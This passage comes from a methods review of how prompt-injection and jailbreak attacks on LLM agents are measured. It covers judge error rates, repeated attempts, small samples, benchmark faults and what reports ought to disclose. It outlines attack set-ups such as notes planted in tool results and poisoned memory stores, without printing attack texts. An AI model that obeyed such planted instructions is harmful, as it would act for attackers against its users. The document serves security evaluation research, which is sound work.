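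A success rate over several attempts can't be reliably converted to a rate per attempt either. GPT-6 Astra's attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark could correspond to an average rate per attempt anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%.

Chouldechova and colleagues also found that as they raised the randomness of Llama 2's responses, the average success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but gave a small chance to many others that had almost none before. A developer who measured only single responses would therefore have missed a large increase in the success of attackers who try repeatedly.

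### Errors by the judge

Even when two studies count in the same way, their judges can make different mistakes. For single attempts, the expected ASR is

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

where α is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

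Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems. Attacks on each succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real successes counted (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Failures counted as successes (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
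| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For A the sum is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46, and for B it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. B looks clearly worse, although the only difference is in how well the judge reads its responses. Using one judge for every model doesn't prevent this, and neither does checking its overall accuracy. The experimenter has to measure both error rates separately for each model, by comparing the judge with people on a sample of responses. The formula can then be turned round to estimate the true rate:

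α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Errors of this kind can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak whose measured success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a language model as the judge.

The largest disagreement comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases gave this attack an ASR of 96.0%, a trained classifier gave it 62.7%, and a language model with detailed scoring instructions gave it 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The 96.0% figure is therefore far too high, but 2.7% may also be wrong, because nobody had checked the language model's judgments against human labels in this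 study. No judge was always the strictest, since the classifier recorded no successes for the science-fiction method while the language model gave it an ASR of 37.3%.

Judging is usually easier in agent tests, but judges can still disagree about partial compliance, as in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore reports both a strict rate, which counts goals completed with the right details, and a relaxed rate, which also counts failed attempts.

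False positives matter most when the true rate is low. If no attack works, α is zero and the expected ASR equals the FPR. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) found that one of AgentDojo's scripts counts a visit to a fixed web address as a successful attack. This happened in 29 of 2,940 runs, and a manual review found no security violation in any of the 29. An error of one percentage point hardly affects a model with an ASR of 40%, but it is as large as the differences between some of the leading models. The error also grows with repeated attempts. If a judge randomly counted 1% of failed attacks as successes, an attacker with 50 attempts per scenario would appear to succeed in about 40% of scenarios even if every attempt failed.

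Running the same cases without the planted text is an easy way to find part of this error. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark with long inputs, the model met the attacker's goal without any attack in 3% of cases on one task and 7% on another. The judge may have been right in those cases, since a model asked to review a paper, for example, will sometimes give the verdict the attacker wanted anyway.

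### Small and overlapping samples

Peters-Gill's team reports several ASRs of 0%, and the samples behind them differ greatly in size. One comes from five runs of the *OMNI-LEAK* attack and another from 949 attacks on GPT-5.5. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a simple upper limit when none of n attacks succeeds:

upper limit = z² / (n + z²)

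If none of five attacks succeeds, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 43%, and the more cautious Clopper-Pearson method gives 52%. If none of 949 attacks succeeds, the Wilson limit is 0.4%, as Peters-Gill and colleagues report.

The second limit assumes 949 independent cases, but these combine only 97 honest tasks with 35 attacker goals. If the model always recognises a goal as suspicious, that goal will fail with every task. Every goal will also fail on a task that the agent solves without opening the poisoned file. If each goal either always worked or never did, the test would contain only 35 independent observations, and the upper limit for zero successes would be about 10%. The right figure is somewhere between 0.4% and 10%, and narrowing it down requires knowing how strongly outcomes are correlated within each goal and each task.

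All 949 cases also use the same standard note, so the interval applies only to that wording, even if the experimenter adds more tasks and goals.

*What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) handles overlap better by resampling whole tasks, which keeps all the runs for one task together. This works for most rates but fails at 0%, because every resample also contains no successes and the interval has zero width.

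Very small tests can show large effects. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) used 16 AgentDojo cases, made from two tasks and two goals in each suite. When the attacker optimised the text, the ASR against an undefended agent on a Llama 3 model rose from 6.25% (one case) to 56.25% (nine cases), which is unlikely to be luck. But 16 cases are too few to rank the defences. For example, the optimised attacks succeeded in five cases against one defence and seven against another.

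### Faults in the benchmarks

Faults in a benchmark can distort the ASR. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, audited three of the benchmarks described earlier and found the most serious fault in *Agent Security Bench*. In that benchmark, the agent selects tools for each part of its task, and the attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tool. But the software added the attacker's tool to the selection even when the agent hadn't chosen it. When the researchers let GPT-4o choose freely from the full set, which still included the attacker's tools, the ASR fell from 73.6% to 9.25%, so most of the measured vulnerability had come from the benchmark.

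Some of those tools also did nothing harmful, so a defence that allowed them was marked as a failure. The utility score was also flawed, because tools returned the same output whatever input the agent gave them, and a model could get full marks by calling every available tool.

AgentDojo's faults mainly affect utility under attack. In several tasks, the planted text replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill it had to pay, so the agent couldn't complete the task whether or not it obeyed the attacker. Another script required a colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that delivered the right summary but also sent a second message failed. After the auditors' repairs, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Studies that used the original scripts may therefore have counted some impossible tasks as failures caused by the attack.

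Bhagwatkar and colleagues also criticise *InjecAgent* for not measuring utility, and they advise against using either it or *Agent Security Bench* in future. They have an interest in this, since the same paper presents their own defence and argues that existing benchmarks are too easy to be informative. But they also tested that defence with stronger attacks. The ASR against it was 0% with AgentDojo's standard note and 30% in the messaging suite with an attacker that escalated in three stages. This supports their complaint about weak attacks, but it also shows that their defence is less effective than the standard test suggests.

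The complaint also applies to other benchmarks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed five and found that all used template attacks that ignored the details of the task.

Shahriyar and colleagues ask whether a modified test is still a test of the original task. A note on an invoice telling the agent to pay someone else doesn't change the task, but replacing the payee on the invoice does. An agent that pays the new payee has done what the invoice requires, though a careless scoring rule would count this as a hijacking.

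For each of 64 tasks, researchers built a genuine attack and a deliberately faulty test that changed the task itself, then ran four small open models on them. They scored the same stored runs under several rules for deciding which tests were valid. One rule accepted any test whose text was similar enough to the original, as measured by embeddings. Under that rule, attackers had hijacked Mistral 7B in all 64 tasks. When the researchers removed the tests that had changed the task, the number fell to 26. The rule had also excluded more than half of the genuine attacks, and restoring those raised the number to 48. Because the faulty tests were deliberate, the result shows how large the error can be, but not how often it occurs in published benchmarks.

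There is some evidence that AgentDojo has the same fault. The places where its messaging suite allows planted text include the identifier of a Slack channel, and changing that identifier changes which channel the agent has to use. When Shahriyar and colleagues added text to every such place, the benchmark's own reference solution stopped working in 40 of 132 cases.

Their ordinary AgentDojo attack runs left the identifier unchanged, but the agent saw the planted text in only 1,089 of 2,592 runs (42%). The models were small and often failed the honest tasks, so they probably stopped or made a mistake before opening the poisoned item. A stronger model might read the planted text far more often and so have more chances to obey it, which could make the model look less secure even if it resisted better.

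Repairs also make comparison harder, because they leave several versions in use under one name. AgentDojo already had a smaller and a larger version. CAISI then fixed bugs in the attack scenarios and added new goals, such as stealing a database, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues released another revised version. The standard note's ASR against GPT-4o was 47.7% in the original study and 57.7% in the auditors' tests on 949 cases without a defence. The added goals may be easier for the attacker, or OpenAI may have updated the model between the two tests, but readers can't tell which from the rates alone.

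### The main studies side by side

This table shows how the main studies define and measure attack success. The four marked A use AgentDojo's tasks and scripts and report results for its handwritten attacks. Those results are roughly comparable when the model is the same. None of the other studies is similar enough to another in the table for their results to be compared.

| Study | Models from | Unit counted | Attempts per unit | What the attacker knows or controls | Delivery guaranteed? | What counts as success | Group |
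|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | 2024 | Task and goal | 1 | One or more tool results; names of user and model | No | Goal fully achieved | A |
| *AgentXploit* | 2025 | Task and goal | Up to 51 | Sees the agent's response and actions | No | Goal achieved | A |
| Nasr and colleagues, automated search | 2025 | Scenario | Up to 800 | Sees everything the agent writes | No | Goal achieved | A |
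| Peters-Gill and colleagues | 2025–2026 | Task and goal | 1 | Tool results; fixed note | No | Goal achieved | A |
| *InjecAgent* | 2023 | Case | 1 | One tool result; fixed text | Yes | Harmful call, or data fetched and sent | – |
| *Agent Security Bench* | 2024 and earlier | Case | 1 | Adds tools; sometimes edits the developer's instructions | Tool forced into the selection | All the attacker's tools used | – |
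| Guo and colleagues, location tests | 2024–2026 | Run in which the agent read the text | 1 | Fixed note in one of 36 places | Yes, by selection | Goal achieved | – |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform* | 2025–2026 | Case | 1 | Texts that had worked on GPT-5.1 | No | Goal achieved | – |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 2025 | Attempt | 1 | Whole conversation and required action | Yes | Action taken and, in most scenarios, concealed | – |
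| *PoisonedRAG* | 2023 and earlier | Target question | 1 | Exact question; adds five passages | No | Response contains the false answer | – |
| *AgentPoison* | 2024 and earlier | Query with the trigger | 1 | Writes to the store; inspects the embedding model | No | Harmful outcome | – |
| Dong and colleagues | 2023–2024 | Later query about the victim | 1, after poisoning | An ordinary user account | No | Malicious reasoning repeated | – |
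| *MemoryDojo* | 2026 | Later task | 1, after poisoning | One tool result in the first session | No | Goal achieved | – |
| Lupinacci and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Model | Six texts, up to three runs each | User's message or a document | Not by every route | Harmful program runs | – |
| Triedman and colleagues | 2024 | Run | 1 | A file or web page that the user asks to open | Nearly | Attempt to run the harmful program | – |
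| *OMNI-LEAK* | 2025 | Run | 1 | Public table; sometimes the database's layout | Yes, by choice of question | Private data reaches the attacker | – |

Two similar figures in the table, Lupinacci's 83.3% for poisoned documents and the highest average ASR in *Agent Security Bench*, 84.3%, can't be compared because the first is a share of models and the second is a share of cases.

Two pairs of results within group A compare a single agent with several agents on the same model. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro, discussed earlier, could easily be due to chance. For GPT-4.1, the attack success rate was 41.5% for handwritten attacks on a single agent and 36.1% for several agents. In both pairs the rate was about five points lower for several agents, but the single-agent tests used fewer cases and a different mix of suites, and the GPT-4.1 test may not have used exactly the same template. Comparing the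 rates suite by suite would remove the difference in mix. The pairs are good evidence that dividing the tools among agents does not have a large effect, but they don't reliably show a small one.

Anthropic and OpenAI both used Gray Swan's benchmark in September 2026 with nearly identical sets of attacks, so their results are the most comparable of any from separate publications outside the table.

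Comparisons within one study are usually safer, because the experimenter can hold the cases, judge and number of attempts constant. Even then, the same text may be a stronger attack on one model than on another. The line of emphasis that roughly doubled GPT-4's ASR on *InjecAgent* in 2024 lowered GPT-4o's ASR from 8.3% to 3.8% in tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues. They suggest that the emphasis made the attack look too obviously malicious.

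### What a report has to disclose

A reader can only judge whether two rates are comparable if both reports include the following:

- **Attacker.** What the attacker could read and change, whether they knew about the defence, and how they chose the texts. A text selected because it beat another model measures transfer.
- **Cases.** The benchmark's version and any repairs, with the number of separate tasks and goals as well as the number of combinations. The report should also state how the experimenter checked that each modified case still tested the original task.
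- **Counting.** The unit, the number of attempts, and the success rate after one attempt as well as after all of them. Results for each scenario show whether a low average hides a few scenarios that almost always fail.
- **Delivery.** How often the agent read the planted text. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) reports this separately from compliance and notes that delivery is certain for one type of file, because the agent software loads it automatically.
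- **Success.** The exact criterion, the judge's error rates for each model, and the result of running the same cases without an attack.
- **Honest work.** Benign utility for each group of tasks, and how many attacked runs achieved both the user's goal and the attacker's. These aren't alternatives, as *SecOPD* (2026) points out, and Shahriyar and colleagues found 186 runs that did both.
- **System.** The model's exact version and settings, the agent software, and which safeguards or fallback models were active.
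- **Uncertainty.** Confidence intervals that allow for shared tasks, goals and attack texts.

If a study's complete logs are available, another researcher can apply a different judge or counting rule to the same runs, as Shaw did. The logs available to Chouldechova and colleagues weren't detailed enough to recalculate the published rates, so they had to run new experiments for their case study.
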